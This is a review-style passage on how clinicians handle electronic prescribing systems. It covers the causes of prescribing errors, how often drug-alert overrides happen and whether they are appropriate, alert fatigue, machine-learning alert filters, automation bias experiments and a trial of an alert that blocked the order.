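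The survey also casts some doubt on the idea that these problems are limited to new systems. The director of AHRQ, the federal agency that funded the Philadelphia study, had called its findings typical of products early in their implementation, although the hospital had been using TDS for about five years when the research began. Ash and colleagues found no correlation between how long a hospital had used order entry and how important its respondents rated any of the eight consequences. This doesn't prove that problems persist, because the survey did not follow any hospital over time, and staff who have fixed the worst faults may start to worry about smaller ones.

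By 2015, researchers had published enough interview and observation studies for a systematic review. For *A Systematic Review Of The Types And Causes Of Prescribing Errors* (2017), Brown, Mulcaster and colleagues searched three databases for studies with qualitative data on errors linked to order entry in hospitals and primary care. They grouped the causes into eight themes. Several had also appeared in the Philadelphia and Sydney studies, including menus that make it easy to select the wrong item and text that doctors misread.

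Inflexible software also led to errors when users who could not enter what they wanted added a typed comment that contradicted the order. For example, a doctor who wants to lower a dose partway through the week might find that the software accepts only one daily dose. She orders 20 mg a day and types "10 mg from Thursday" in the comment box. On Thursday, a nurse who reads only the main line of the order gives 20 mg. The software gives no warning because it cannot interpret the comment. Brown and colleagues suggested that decision support able to check typed comments might prevent some of these errors.

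Eight themes recurred, so the problems were probably not limited to one old product. The recurrence doesn't show which theme causes the most errors, because a rare but vivid mishap can come up in as many interviews as a common one.

### Asking soon after the error

People's memories of their errors can also be a poor guide to the causes. In the early years of order entry, researchers relying on focus groups and surveys thought that doctors ordered for the wrong patient mainly by clicking on a neighbouring name. Later researchers tested this by interviewing clinicians shortly after they made such an error.

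*A framework for developing, validating, and utilizing automated measures of order errors* (Spector, Grauer and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers identify and interview clinicians who may have placed an order for the wrong patient. A program searches the ordering system's logs for cases where a clinician places an order, cancels it within ten minutes, and places the same order for a different patient within the next ten. A researcher phones the clinician within six hours and asks open-ended questions about what happened. In interviews of this kind, misclicks on a neighbouring name accounted for 10.6% of wrong-patient orders, and interruptions for 80.6%.

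This is better evidence about causes than a survey covering three months, but the sample includes only errors that clinicians noticed and corrected themselves within minutes. It excludes cases where a doctor clicked on the wrong name and never noticed. The two explanations also overlap. When a doctor returns from a phone call to a screen that doesn't show the patient's name, both the interruption and the screen's design can contribute to an error. In Philadelphia, Koppel and colleagues had mentioned interruptions alongside small type and alphabetical lists. The 23 doctors, nurses and pharmacists in *A qualitative study of prescribing errors among multi-professional prescribers* (2020) likewise described several causes contributing to a single error.

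The logs also show that a difficulty can be common while the errors it leads to are much rarer. More than half of the Philadelphia residents surveyed said they had sometimes struggled to tell which patient they were ordering for. In the health system that Spector and colleagues studied, clinicians cancelled an order and re-entered it for another patient about once in every 1,900 orders in 2018. The software was different, and the count leaves out errors that nobody corrected, but someone who saw only the survey figure could easily assume that such errors were much more common.

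Even when the explanation for an error is plausible, the obvious remedy may not work. A federal safety guide recommended, based on expert opinion, that systems display only one patient's record at a time. In a randomized trial of this restriction with 3,356 clinicians, those limited to one record made wrong-patient errors about as often as those who could open four.

Researchers can also start from errors found in an audit and work back to the cause. Raban, Merchant and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding prescribing errors for system optimisation*, used children's prescribing errors to update a classification of mechanisms they had built from audits at two adult hospitals. This approach lets researchers count how many errors each mechanism produced, which they can't do with interviews, but the auditors still have to infer what the doctor was trying to order.

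### How staff find these errors

For *Strategies used to detect and mitigate system-related errors over time* (2024), Kinlay, Zheng and colleagues interviewed 25 people at three Sydney hospitals that used Cerner Millennium. Fifteen were doctors, nurses or pharmacists who used the system, and ten helped to run it. The interviewees said that front-line clinicians found most system-related errors. Pharmacists noticed them when reviewing orders, and nurses noticed them during routine checks before giving a drug.

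Some interviewees said nurses found this difficult because they had to infer the doctor's intention from the recorded order. An order for 10 mg looks the same on the nurse's list whether the doctor chose that dose for a frail patient or mistook a stock size for a normal dose. Pharmacists have more information to work with. In *Prescribing Errors and Pharmacist Interventions in Paediatric Primary Health Care* (2026), which covers prescribing errors of all kinds at a Saudi health centre, pharmacists described looking up doses in reference works and recalculating them.

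The people who maintained the software in Sydney depended on clinicians to catch and report these errors. One pharmacist on the support team said they received no alerts about such errors from the system. The team also looked for patterns in monthly reports of pharmacists' interventions. Staff occasionally found a fault before it affected anyone. For example, testers of a new cancer module discovered that chemotherapy orders did not display all their components.

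The statement that clinicians find most of these errors applies only to errors that someone finds, because interviewees can't describe errors that nobody noticed. A pharmacist from each hospital's support team had also helped to choose interviewees who knew about the subject. In the earlier audit of two Sydney hospitals, there were signs that staff had caught only 13% of system-related errors. Both findings can be true if most errors go unnoticed and clinicians find most of the others.

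Some of the faults the hospitals fixed resembled those in Philadelphia. Doctors had ordered two anti-clotting drugs for the same patient, reportedly because the ordering screen did not show the patient's current drugs. The hospitals added an alert for this combination. They also added an alert for antibiotics whose first dose was more than an hour away, because many doctors had accepted a default time without noticing the delay.

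The interviewees disagreed about whether such changes had reduced total errors. Some thought errors declined as staff got used to the system, while one pharmacist thought the number had stayed the same and only the types had changed. Kinlay and colleagues did not measure error rates, so they could not settle the question. Experience seemed to introduce at least one new error, in which doctors who knew the software well copied a patient's drugs from an earlier admission without asking what the patient was taking now. A pharmacist or nurse who checks later orders against that list is unlikely to notice that it is out of date.

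## How often drug warnings are overridden, and how often wrongly

Ordering software logs every alert it displays and what the prescriber did next. Researchers can use these logs to establish how often clinicians dismiss a warning, which they can't do from surveys and interviews. The logs don't show whether the prescriber was right, so researchers also take a sample of overrides and read the patients' charts.

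### How reviewers judge an override

Suppose the kidney alert appears for the woman on levofloxacin and her doctor dismisses it. The log records the drug, the time, the doctor's name and any reason the doctor picked from a menu. A reviewer then checks her blood tests. The override was appropriate if her kidneys had recovered by the time the doctor dismissed the alert.

Researchers write criteria for each type of alert in advance, and usually two reviewers apply them independently. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, compared 23 studies and found that reviewers agreed closely. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, ranged from 0.79 to 0.97, where 1 is perfect. The reviewers therefore applied their criteria consistently, but the criteria could still have been too strict or too lenient.

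The share of overrides judged appropriate can depend heavily on the reviewers' criteria. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, the study of Boston primary care practices, reviewers judged 338 of 496 overridden interaction alerts (68.2%) appropriate. Poly and colleagues list another study of outpatient alerts from the same three years. It had the same 60.2% override rate for interaction alerts, but its reviewers judged only 12% of those overrides appropriate. The matching rates suggest that both studies used the same log. If so, the gap comes mainly from how the reviewers chose and judged the overrides, not from how the doctors behaved.

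One possible reason is how much credit reviewers gave doctors for promising to take precautions. The Boston panel rejected 158 of the 496 overrides because the drug pair was too dangerous, such as sildenafil with nitroglycerin, which can make blood pressure drop sharply. It accepted the other 338, often because the doctor had promised to manage the risk. A pharmacist then checked the charts and found that doctors had promised to monitor the patient in 121 of the accepted cases but had done so in only 43 (35.5%). Across all the stated reasons, the pharmacist found support in the charts in 214 cases, so 43% of the 496 overrides were appropriate by this stricter test.

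Doctors who record no reason for an override may still have had one. For 80 overrides, doctors chose "other" and typed no explanation, but the pharmacist found a possible reason in the notes for 70 of them. The most common was that the patient had taken the two drugs together before.

The 496 overrides also came from the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates, eight from each, so they don't represent the whole network.

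Logs can also make doctors look more compliant with alerts than they are. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses* found that many doctors who cancelled an order after an alert later placed the same order again, so it counted an identical order within 48 hours as an override. A study that doesn't do this will report too few overrides. A doctor who overrides an interaction alert may also order an extra blood test because of it, in which case the log wrongly suggests that the alert was ignored.

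### How many alerts clinicians override

*Drug interaction alert override rates in the Meaningful Use era* (Bryant, Fletcher and Payne, 2014) covers four days of interaction and allergy alerts in a large American teaching hospital system. Physicians overrode 2,280 of 2,455 alerts, or 93%, although the hospitals had worked hard to reduce needless alerts.

Rates elsewhere are mostly lower. Bell, Garfield and colleagues (2018) watched prescribers on three English cardiology wards for *Mixed methods study of medication-related decision support alerts*. *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System* covers an academic emergency department, and *Safer prescription of drugs* covers primary care in Catalonia.

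| Setting | Alerts | Share overridden |
| --- | --- | --- |
| American teaching hospital system, 2013 | 2,455 interaction and allergy alerts | 93% |
| Six Boston intensive care units, 2016–2017 | 24,231 alerts of five types | 88.5% |
| 793-bed teaching hospital, three years | Allergy, interaction and duplicate-drug alerts | 73.3% |
| Catalan primary care, 2016–2018 | 4.38 million alerts of several types | 72% |
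| English cardiology wards | 199 alerts seen by observers | 69% |
| Academic emergency department | 102,887 drug alerts | 64% |
| Boston primary care, 2009–2011 | 24,849 interaction alerts | 60% |

The Boston practices have the lowest override rate in the table. They had already removed many unimportant warnings, and they showed the least serious interactions in messages that did not interrupt the doctor. This fits the idea that doctors respond more often to better alerts, but the practices also differed from the hospitals in their patients, drugs and software.

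*Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025), the newest meta-analysis, covered 44 studies and estimated that clinicians override 79.8% of drug-drug interaction alerts (95% confidence interval 73.0% to 86.7%). A smaller meta-analysis of 16 studies, *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024), estimated 90%. Neither average is much use for predicting the rate at a particular hospital, because rates in the individual studies in the 2025 review ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%. The share of overrides judged inappropriate in those studies ranged from 3.2% to over 90%.

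### How many overrides are wrong

The 73.3% in the table comes from the study summarized in AHRQ PSNet's *Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients* (2019). The study's reviewers judged about 60% of overrides appropriate. It may not be reliable to multiply the two figures to estimate that doctors overrode 73 of every 100 alerts, about 44 of them rightly and 29 wrongly.

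That calculation is invalid because the figures cover different alerts. The 73.3% covers allergy, interaction and duplicate-drug alerts. The 60% also includes overrides of alerts that suggested a different drug because of the patient's kidney function or age, or the hospital's list of preferred drugs. A proper calculation can be done with the rates for each alert type, which Poly and colleagues list.

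| Per 100 alerts of each type | Overridden | Rightly | Wrongly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Allergy | 82 | 79 | 3 |
| Interaction | 68 | 42 | 26 |
| Duplicate drug | 52 | 51 | 1 |

The overall number of wrong overrides depends on how common each type of alert was. Only some mixes of the three types fit the average override rate of 73.3%. Among those, the highest number of wrong overrides is 17 per 100 alerts, from a mix of about 63 interaction alerts and 37 allergy alerts. The figure of 29 is therefore much too high for these three types.

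Even the 60% may not describe the hospital's overrides as a whole. Reviewers considered 98% of duplicate-drug overrides appropriate, but only 2.2% of overrides of kidney-related suggestions. The simple average of the rates for all six types is 61%, close to the overall figure, so the reviewers may have judged a similar number of each type regardless of how often each occurred on the wards.

Other studies found the opposite of what the 2.2% figure for kidney alerts suggests. According to EHRIntelligence, clinicians in a study of a commercial records system overrode all 37,100 alerts suggesting a dose change, and reviewers judged 90.5% of the overrides appropriate. Dismissing every alert unread would have produced the same rate. The reviewers considered only 12.5% of the alerts appropriate.

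The quality of alerts affects the share of overrides judged appropriate. In intensive care units at Brigham and Women's Hospital, reviewers judged 27% of kidney-alert overrides appropriate between 2009 and 2011, and 87.5% in 2016 and 2017. This doesn't mean that doctors' judgment had improved, because between the two periods the hospital replaced its own software, whose kidney alerts were narrowly targeted, with a commercial product. Half of the overridden kidney alerts in the later study concerned potassium, magnesium and similar supplements. The researchers considered these alerts clinically insignificant, and the old system didn't have them.

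A high share of appropriate overrides can therefore be a sign of bad alerts. When alerts are good, doctors may override only a few, nearly all of them wrongly. In the later intensive care study, alerts about drugs unsuitable for older patients worked well, since doctors overrode just 2.3% of them. Reviewers examined 21 of those overrides and judged 18 wrong.

### Injuries after overrides

Few studies follow patients to see what happens after an override. O'Sullivan and colleagues found that only five of the 44 studies they reviewed assessed clinical outcomes.

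Researchers at an academic health center examined alerts from April 2016 to March 2017 about high-priority drug interactions. Clinicians overrode 15,318 of 16,011 alerts (95.7%). About 221 of the alerts involved the most dangerous drug pairs, which experts had said the software should block outright. Clinicians overrode 193 of these. Reviewers considered only one of those 193 overrides appropriate, compared with 68.7% of a sample of the other overrides.

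The study's overall figure for appropriate overrides is 45.4%, but this gives far too much weight to the most dangerous drug pairs. Reviewers examined all 193 overrides involving those pairs and only 371 of the other 15,125. Adjusting for this raises the figure to about 68%.

Patients received the drug after 423 of the 564 overrides that the reviewers examined, and 29 of those cases involved an adverse drug event (ADE). The published ADE rates are 9.4% after wrong overrides (about 20 of 212 cases) and 4.3% after appropriate ones (about nine of 211). The risk was therefore roughly twice as high after wrong overrides, with about five more ADEs for every 100 times a patient received the drug.

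In the later intensive care study, reviewers judged 81.6% of 2,448 overrides appropriate. The odds of an adverse drug event were about six times as high after an inappropriate override as after an appropriate one (odds ratio 6.14, 95% confidence interval 4.63 to 7.71), a larger ratio than in the earlier study.

This ratio is based on small numbers. Patients received the drug after 1,636 of the overrides, and reviewers found 56 adverse drug events. They were certain the drug was the cause in only four cases. In the other 52, the patient's illness could also have been the cause. Thirty-six of the 56 events were a prolonged QT interval, a change in the heart's electrical activity that raises the risk of a dangerous rhythm but is not itself an injury.

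One patient already had a long QT interval on admission. A doctor overrode an alert about combining trazodone, an antidepressant, with the HIV drug ritonavir, and the patient was also receiving an antipsychotic for agitation. The patient's heart stopped, and the patient died a few days later. Reviewers considered it possible, but not certain, that the drugs were the cause.

The study gives rates of 16.5 ADEs per 100 wrong overrides and 2.74 per 100 appropriate ones. These can't both be rates for all overrides, because about 450 overrides were wrong, and 16.5% of 450 is 74, more than the 56 ADEs the reviewers found in total. If the rates instead cover only overrides after which the patient received the drug, they imply about 13 ADEs after wrong overrides and 43 after appropriate ones. Most of the ADEs would then have followed appropriate overrides, because those were much more common.

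On this reading, patients received the drug after only about 80 of the 450 wrong overrides. Pharmacists or nurses may have stopped many of the rest, which would be impressive, but the published numbers may also contain another error.

Neither study shows how many injuries doctors would have prevented by following the alerts. Reviewers call an override wrong when the warning applied to the patient, so patients whose alerts were wrongly overridden were already at higher risk. Some would have needed the drug anyway, and an alternative could also have caused harm. The ratios are better evidence that the alerts could identify patients at risk.

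### When pharmacists override too

A doctor's override is less dangerous if a pharmacist independently reviews the same warning, but pharmacists override warnings too. At a hospital in Jeddah, Saudi Arabia, researchers collected 11,350 high-level alerts that both a physician and a pharmacist had overridden in the last four months of 2020. Drug interactions accounted for 57% of the alerts and doses for 41%. The study included only alerts that both had overridden, so it can't show how often pharmacists stopped an order after a doctor overrode the alert.

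*Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* reports that, between 2019 and 2021, prescribers at a large teaching hospital overrode 88.2% of 38,409 alerts about very severe interactions. Pharmacists who reviewed the overrides recommended a change in 3.2% of cases. Prescribers accepted 79.2% of those recommendations, or about 2.5% of all reviewed overrides.

This is far below the share of interaction overrides that reviewers in other studies called wrong. The pharmacists may have missed some dangerous combinations, but the alerts were also poor. Nearly half were for an anti-clotting tablet combined with an injected anti-clotting drug. Taking both can cause serious bleeding, but doctors often stop one as they start the other. The researchers blamed false alarms partly on the software, which checked too wide a period and so could treat drugs given at different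 times as overlapping.

Pharmacists complain about their alerts much as doctors do. In a survey reported by Drug Topics (2026), they commonly mentioned getting too many alerts and seeing warnings that conflicted with their clinical judgment.

### Exhausted doctors or irrelevant alerts

Researchers seldom test whether alert fatigue causes overrides. Ray and colleagues examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one that defined alert fatigue in a measurable way. Studies often use the override rate as a proxy for fatigue, which makes it circular to explain overrides by fatigue.

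Doctors might override a large share of alerts because they have seen so many that they no longer read them, or because the alerts they read don't apply to their patients. If the first explanation is right, doctors who see the most alerts should override the largest share.

Bryant and colleagues found no sign that physicians who received more alerts overrode a larger share of them. The number of alerts explained only about 3% of the variation in override rates, and the correlation could easily have been due to chance (P = 0.41). But the test was weak. Physicians saw an average of only 1.3 alerts a day, and they overrode so many that those who got more alerts had little room to override a larger share. The study also counted only interaction and allergy alerts, and doctors may have been tired of other interruptions.

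*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) analyzed three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York, including about 326,000 drug alerts and 1.27 million reminders about other care, such as vaccinations. Clinicians with more patients or more visits were no less likely to accept alerts. But acceptance of reminders was 30% lower for each additional reminder per visit, and a further 10% lower for each rise of five percentage points in the share of reminders that were repeats.

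They also looked for desensitization, in which people respond to an alert at first and then stop noticing it, but found no such decline in responses to six newly introduced reminders.

These results are about reminders and may not apply to drug alerts. Clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of drug alerts, so the rate could hardly go lower. After adjustment, more repetition was still associated with lower acceptance of drug alerts, but this could have been due to chance. Nearly a third of a typical clinician's drug alerts were repeats for the same patient within a year. A doctor who has already decided that a combination is safe for a patient has little reason to reconsider it at each renewal, so ignoring a repeat isn't necessarily a sign of fatigue.

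Ray and colleagues argue that similar override rates for all types of alert would point more strongly to fatigue, because a fatigued doctor would ignore useful and useless warnings alike. In the Brigham intensive care units, doctors overrode 97.1% of kidney alerts but only 2.3% of alerts about drugs for older patients. The same doctors, with the same total alert load, were still able to respond to some warnings.

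Genetic alerts show a similar contrast. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers warnings about common painkillers for patients whose genes slow the breakdown of these drugs. Clinicians accepted 1,479 of 2,361 alerts (63%), and the rate stayed between 60% and 66% from 2020 to 2024. They accepted only 40% of alerts for patients who had taken such painkillers before, compared with 96% (912 of 949) for other patients. They seem to have weighed each warning against the patient's history, although past use of a painkiller doesn't prove that it is safe.

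In the emergency department study, doctors overrode 57% of alerts for the most urgent patients and 69% for the least urgent. Exhaustion alone would not explain the difference, but the two groups may have needed different drugs and so triggered different alerts.

Some evidence fits alert fatigue. In Catalonia, the number of alerts rose from 1.17 million in 2016 to 1.77 million in 2018, while the number of new prescriptions hardly changed. The share of alerts that doctors accepted fell from 31% to 26%. Doctors may have tired of the extra alerts, or the extra alerts may have been less useful. But the number of accepted alerts still rose from about 363,000 to 458,000, so the extra alerts may have prevented some errors.

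Topaz, Seger and colleagues (2015) found in *High Override Rate for Opioid Drug-allergy Interaction Alerts* that overrides of opioid allergy alerts also became more common at two Boston hospitals between 2004 and 2013. By 2013, clinicians overrode 89.7% of them. But 38.2% of the recorded reactions, such as an upset stomach, were not true allergies. If morphine once made a patient feel sick, a doctor could get an allergy alert every time they ordered it for that patient, and would often be right to override it.

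Clinicians use "alert fatigue" to mean several things. In interviews for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, hospital staff mentioned time pressure, information overload, and alerts that were irrelevant or appeared at the wrong moment. One doctor described opening a chart for a specific purpose and dismissing an alert about something else. Another participant said the alerts at their workplace were so ineffective that nobody relied on them, and therefore they caused no fatigue.

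The evidence suggests that clinicians override alerts mainly because many are irrelevant or repeated. It gives much less support to exhaustion from the number of alerts alone. It doesn't rule out habit, since a doctor who has dismissed hundreds of useless interaction alerts may stop reading them and miss an important one, even on a quiet day. Irrelevance doesn't easily explain overrides of alerts for the most dangerous drug pairs, because reviewers judged nearly all of those overrides wrong. Clinicians paid these alerts some attention, though far too little, accepting 13% of them compared with 4% of other high-priority alerts.

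### Hospitals that cut their alerts

If useless alerts lead doctors to ignore useful ones, removing them should improve the response to the rest. Johns Hopkins Bayview Medical Center, a 400-bed hospital in Baltimore, tried this in January 2014 by switching off all drug interaction alerts of intermediate severity and keeping only the severe ones. *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019) compares the five months before the change with the five months after.

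The share of drug orders that triggered an alert fell from 25.6% to 16.0%, and the share of those orders that clinicians cancelled in response rose from 5.3% to 7.4%. But the total number of orders cancelled in response to an alert fell from about 3,300 to about 2,900.

To tell which warning a clinician was responding to, the researchers also looked separately at orders that triggered only one alert.

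| Type of alert | Accepted before | Accepted after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interaction | 398 of 19,217 (2.1%) | 175 of 4,461 (3.9%) |
| Duplicate drug | 1,429 of 18,544 (7.7%) | 1,799 of 23,290 (7.7%) |
| Allergy | 486 of 2,274 (21.4%) | 394 of 2,199 (17.9%) |

The acceptance rate for interaction alerts rose from 2.1% to 3.9% after intermediate alerts were removed, but this doesn't show that clinicians were paying more attention. The researchers could not separate severe from intermediate alerts in the earlier period. If clinicians had always accepted 3.9% of severe alerts and about 1.5% of intermediate ones, removing the intermediate alerts would have produced the same rise without any change in behavior.

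Duplicate and allergy alerts provide a better test because the hospital did not change the rules for them. If clinicians had been tired of interaction warnings, they should have accepted more of these alerts once most of the interaction warnings disappeared. They accepted the same share of duplicate alerts as before and a slightly smaller share of allergy alerts. The comparison is imperfect because some orders that used to trigger two alerts now triggered one and so entered the analysis. The cut may also have been too small, since one order in six still triggered an alert, and five months may be too short for habits to change.

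The researchers found only a few earlier studies of hospitals that had reduced their alerts, and the results were inconsistent. Two of these studies reported no change in the share of alerts that clinicians accepted. Cutting alerts can still be worthwhile because it saves time, even if it doesn't make doctors more attentive. At Bayview, about 22,600 fewer orders triggered an alert over five months. The missing warnings might have prevented some injuries, but the study did not measure this.

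Some hospitals keep the minor alerts but make the serious ones look or behave differently. *Pharmacists' Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review* describes a comparison of two hospitals in 2004. Clinicians accepted all of the most severe warnings at the hospital whose software sorted alerts by severity, and 34% at the other. But complete acceptance may just mean that doctors had no choice. In the Boston primary care network, for example, doctors who got a top-level alert had to stop one of the two drugs before they could continue. Trials have tested whether blocking orders in this way is safe.

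Decision support can be useful even when doctors override most of its alerts. *Making Healthcare Safer IV*, a federal evidence review, found moderately strong evidence that order entry with decision support reduces medication errors, despite high override rates. It also found moderately strong evidence that improved or better-targeted decision support reduces both errors and adverse drug events. If a hospital displays 100,000 alerts and doctors change 5,000 orders in response, the override rate is 95%, but the benefit could still be large.

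### Filtering alerts with machine learning

Some newer systems try to raise the positive predictive value of alerts by learning from past prescriptions and flagging orders that look unusual for that kind of patient.

*Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm* reports results from Sheba Medical Center in Israel, which used a machine-learning system called MedAware. The system produced nearly 100 times fewer alerts than the hospital's old rules, and its alerts were five times as likely to be clinically relevant. They also led to more than eight times as many prescribing changes.

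The last figure is probably a rate per alert. If it were a total, doctors would have made eight times as many changes in response to a hundredth as many alerts, so each alert would have been about 800 times as likely to lead to a change. That is possible only if doctors had ignored almost every old alert. If the figure is a rate per alert, doctors changed only about a twelfth as many orders in total. That could still be an improvement if most of the old changes were trivial, but it could also mean that the new system missed errors the old rules would have flagged.

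A study at two academic medical centers in Boston avoided part of this problem by checking how MedAware's alerts overlapped with those of the existing software. MedAware generated 10,668 alerts, 68.2% of which the existing software would not have produced. Reviewers who read a sample of charts judged 79.7% of the alerts clinically valid, whereas reviewers of the commercial system considered only 12.5% of its dose-change alerts appropriate. Most of MedAware's alerts were therefore worth considering, but the study doesn't show how many errors MedAware missed, because the reviewers started from the alerts.

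MedGuard, a Taiwanese system, warns when no diagnosis on a prescription explains one of the drugs. *Evaluation of Diagnostic Recommendations Embedded in Medication Alerts* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tracked how 44 physicians at a hospital in Taichung responded to its warnings throughout 2023. The software flagged 10,006 of 438,558 prescriptions (2.28%), and physicians accepted its advice for 56.55% of the flagged prescriptions.

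Both numbers look excellent beside the usual override rates, but physicians often accepted MedGuard's advice without changing a drug. When an alert suggested a missing diagnosis, the physician could accept it by adding that diagnosis to the record. All 92 accepted suggestions for amlodipine, a blood pressure drug, added a diagnosis of high blood pressure. These additions made the record more accurate, and later checks may depend on them, but the patients were probably already getting the right drug. Liu and colleagues did not separate these cases from corrected prescriptions, and they did not measure injuries. The research team included staff of the company that developed MedGuard, and the study had no comparison group.

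The acceptance rate also fell from 72% at the start of the year to 51% near the end. The software flagged only a small share of prescriptions throughout, but physicians may still have tired of its warnings. Another possible explanation is that the number of physicians using it grew from 17 to 44 over the year, and those who joined later may have been less enthusiastic or worked in specialties where the advice was worse. Acceptance was 97% in ophthalmology and 11% in cancer and blood diseases. Following only the first 17 physicians would show whether individual doctors lost interest.

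A prototype allergy-alert system called HELIOT combines written descriptions of a patient's past reactions with data on the drugs the patient has since tolerated. *Computational Approaches to Penicillin Allergy De-labelling* reports that HELIOT had better positive predictive value and sensitivity than ordinary rules, but its developers tested it on synthetic patients. Real allergy records are often vague or wrong, so the result may not hold for them.

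## Experiments on how clinicians respond to right and wrong advice

Experimenters can decide in advance which advice will be right and which will be wrong, so they can count both the problems clinicians miss when no alert appears and the wrong alerts they follow. Alert logs, by contrast, omit errors that the software failed to flag, and reviewers can judge only afterwards whether a warning was right.

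### Medical students with good and bad alerts

Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, asked 120 Australian medical students in their final two years to prescribe for nine invented patients. For each patient, the students read a short history and entered a list of three or eight drugs into a simulated ordering system. Only one drug on each list was dangerous for that patient. A clinical pharmacist rated one of the nine errors as potentially lethal, five as serious and three as significant. The students could open a standard drug reference at any time and use it to find the error.

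Each student prescribed for three patients with no alerts, three with correct alerts and three with incorrect ones. The correct alerts flagged only the dangerous drug, while the incorrect ones flagged a safe drug instead of the dangerous one.

| | No alerts | Correct alerts | Incorrect alerts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scenarios analyzed | 324 | 338 | 356 |
| Student missed the dangerous drug | 49% | 8% | 78% |
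| Student left out the safe comparison drug | 7% | 5% | 64% |

Students working without alerts missed half of the dangerous drugs, so correct alerts helped a great deal. With incorrect alerts, they did worse than with none, missing 29 more dangerous drugs per 100 patients and leaving out 57 more safe ones.

Lyell and colleagues attribute the extra misses to the absence of a warning. Their design can't separate this from the effect of the false alert, because the two always occurred together. A student who had just dealt with a warning about one drug may have stopped looking, assuming that the software had found the problem. Scenarios with a missing warning but no false alert would have shown how much the missing warning mattered by itself.

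The figures also give a rough idea of how accurate such software has to be. Suppose it were right for some patients, and for the rest it both missed dangerous drugs and warned about safe ones. Students would then miss fewer dangerous drugs than with no alerts if the software was right at least 41% of the time. If leaving out a safe drug counts as much as prescribing a dangerous one, the software would have to be right about two-thirds of the time to be better than no alerts. These estimates assume that students would trust bad software as much as good software. Real prescriptions also differ from the ones tested, because most contain no error.

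Alerts did not help with ordinary slips, such as copying a dose wrongly or forgetting a drug on the list. Students made 314 such slips. When the alerts were correct, slips made up about two-thirds of the remaining errors (86 of 132).

Lyell and colleagues expected interruptions and complicated cases to make students rely more on the software, but neither did. This result is only weak evidence that interruptions and complexity don't matter. Students without alerts missed about half of the errors in both simple and complicated cases, so the cases may not have differed enough in difficulty. Interruptions may have had little effect because the half-finished order stayed on the screen and showed students where they had stopped.

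### Why the students obeyed

The students overrode 8% of the correct alerts and 36% of the false ones, or about 22% overall. In the hospital studies of alert logs, clinicians overrode most alerts, and those in one hospital system overrode 93%.

The students' introduction to the software explains part of the difference. The researchers told them that early testing had shown the alerts to be "highly accurate", though occasionally wrong, and showed them a video in which the alerts worked properly. Half of the alerts were false, but the researchers did not debrief the students until the end. Hospital doctors, by contrast, have had months or years to learn how often the alerts are irrelevant.

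In *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists' Trust in Automated Pill Recognition*, Kim, Rowell and colleagues (2026) had 50 American pharmacists check pictures of filled pill bottles using a program that was right about 79% of the time. After each check, the pharmacists learned whether the program had been right, then rated their trust in it from 0 to 100. Trust changed by an average of 15.8 points after the program made an error and by 3.0 points after it was correct. On those averages, it took about five correct answers to make up for one mistake. Trust ratings are not the same as behavior, but the result fits the idea that false alarms teach people to discount a warning, and it suggests that they can learn this quickly.

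Obeying also had no downside for the students, because the researchers had told them to deal with an error by leaving the drug out, without finding a substitute. A doctor who cancels an antibiotic still has to treat the infection. The doctor may also know that the patient has taken the same two drugs together for years, whereas the students had only a few lines of history. More than half of the students rated their own knowledge of medicines as fair or worse.

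Lyell and colleagues did not warn any students that the alerts were unreliable, and they tested no experienced doctors, so the experiment can't show how much a warning or experience would matter. However, they cite an earlier experiment in which general practitioners, despite their experience, changed correct prescribing decisions to incorrect ones after receiving wrong advice.

A doctor who dismisses most alerts can still rely on the software too much, because they may treat the absence of a warning as a sign that an order is safe. Doctors may therefore learn from bad alerts to reject false warnings without learning to look for problems the software misses. Alert logs can't detect this reliance, because they record nothing when no alert appears.

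Advice to double-check is unlikely to solve the problem, since the students had already received it. Some followed it, including one who overrode a false alert and explained that the drug reference listed no such interaction. But Lyell and colleagues note that prompts to verify and training about automation bias have had little success in other fields. Some people make the error even after looking at information that shows the automation is wrong.

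### An alert that blocked the order

If doctors override too many warnings, a hospital can make the warnings harder to override. Strom and Schinnar (2011), in *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects*, describe their team's randomized trial of this approach at two University of Pennsylvania hospitals, first published in 2010. The trial dealt with orders for warfarin, an anti-clotting drug, together with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, a common antibiotic. Patients who take both are much more likely to bleed. Pharmacists were already phoning doctors who ordered the two together, but some doctors continued to order both.

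The researchers randomly assigned 1,971 resident physicians and nurse practitioners to a new alert or to the usual phone call. Clinicians who got the alert saw a message that the system could not process the antibiotic order. To get the antibiotic anyway, they had to phone the pharmacy or enter that the patient needed it to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia. They used the pneumonia exception for only seven alerts.

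Clinicians did not reorder the drug within ten minutes after 111 of 194 alerts (57%). In the control group, the software logged alerts without showing them, and clinicians did not reorder after 20 of 148 (13.5%). Strom and Schinnar describe the alert group as 88% less likely to reorder, but it was the odds of reordering that were 88% lower. Clinicians reordered after 43% of alerts in the alert group and 86.5% in the control group, so the rate was about half as high.

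The 57% may overstate how often clinicians gave up the combination, because a doctor who reordered the drug after 15 minutes, or obtained it by phone, could count as having responded in the intended way. The 194 alerts came from only 55 clinicians, so some probably triggered the alert several times while trying to order the same drug. The response was best in the first three months and then steadily declined, although the two groups still differed at the end.

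The university's ethics board had at first questioned whether it was right to withhold such a promising alert from half of the clinicians. It approved the trial on condition that the researchers check for harm every month. About a month before the planned end, the board stopped the trial because the alert had led to problems for four patients:

- One patient got the antibiotic three days late.
- A critically ill patient did not get it to prevent infection.
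- Two patients got their warfarin late, one by a day and the other by three days.

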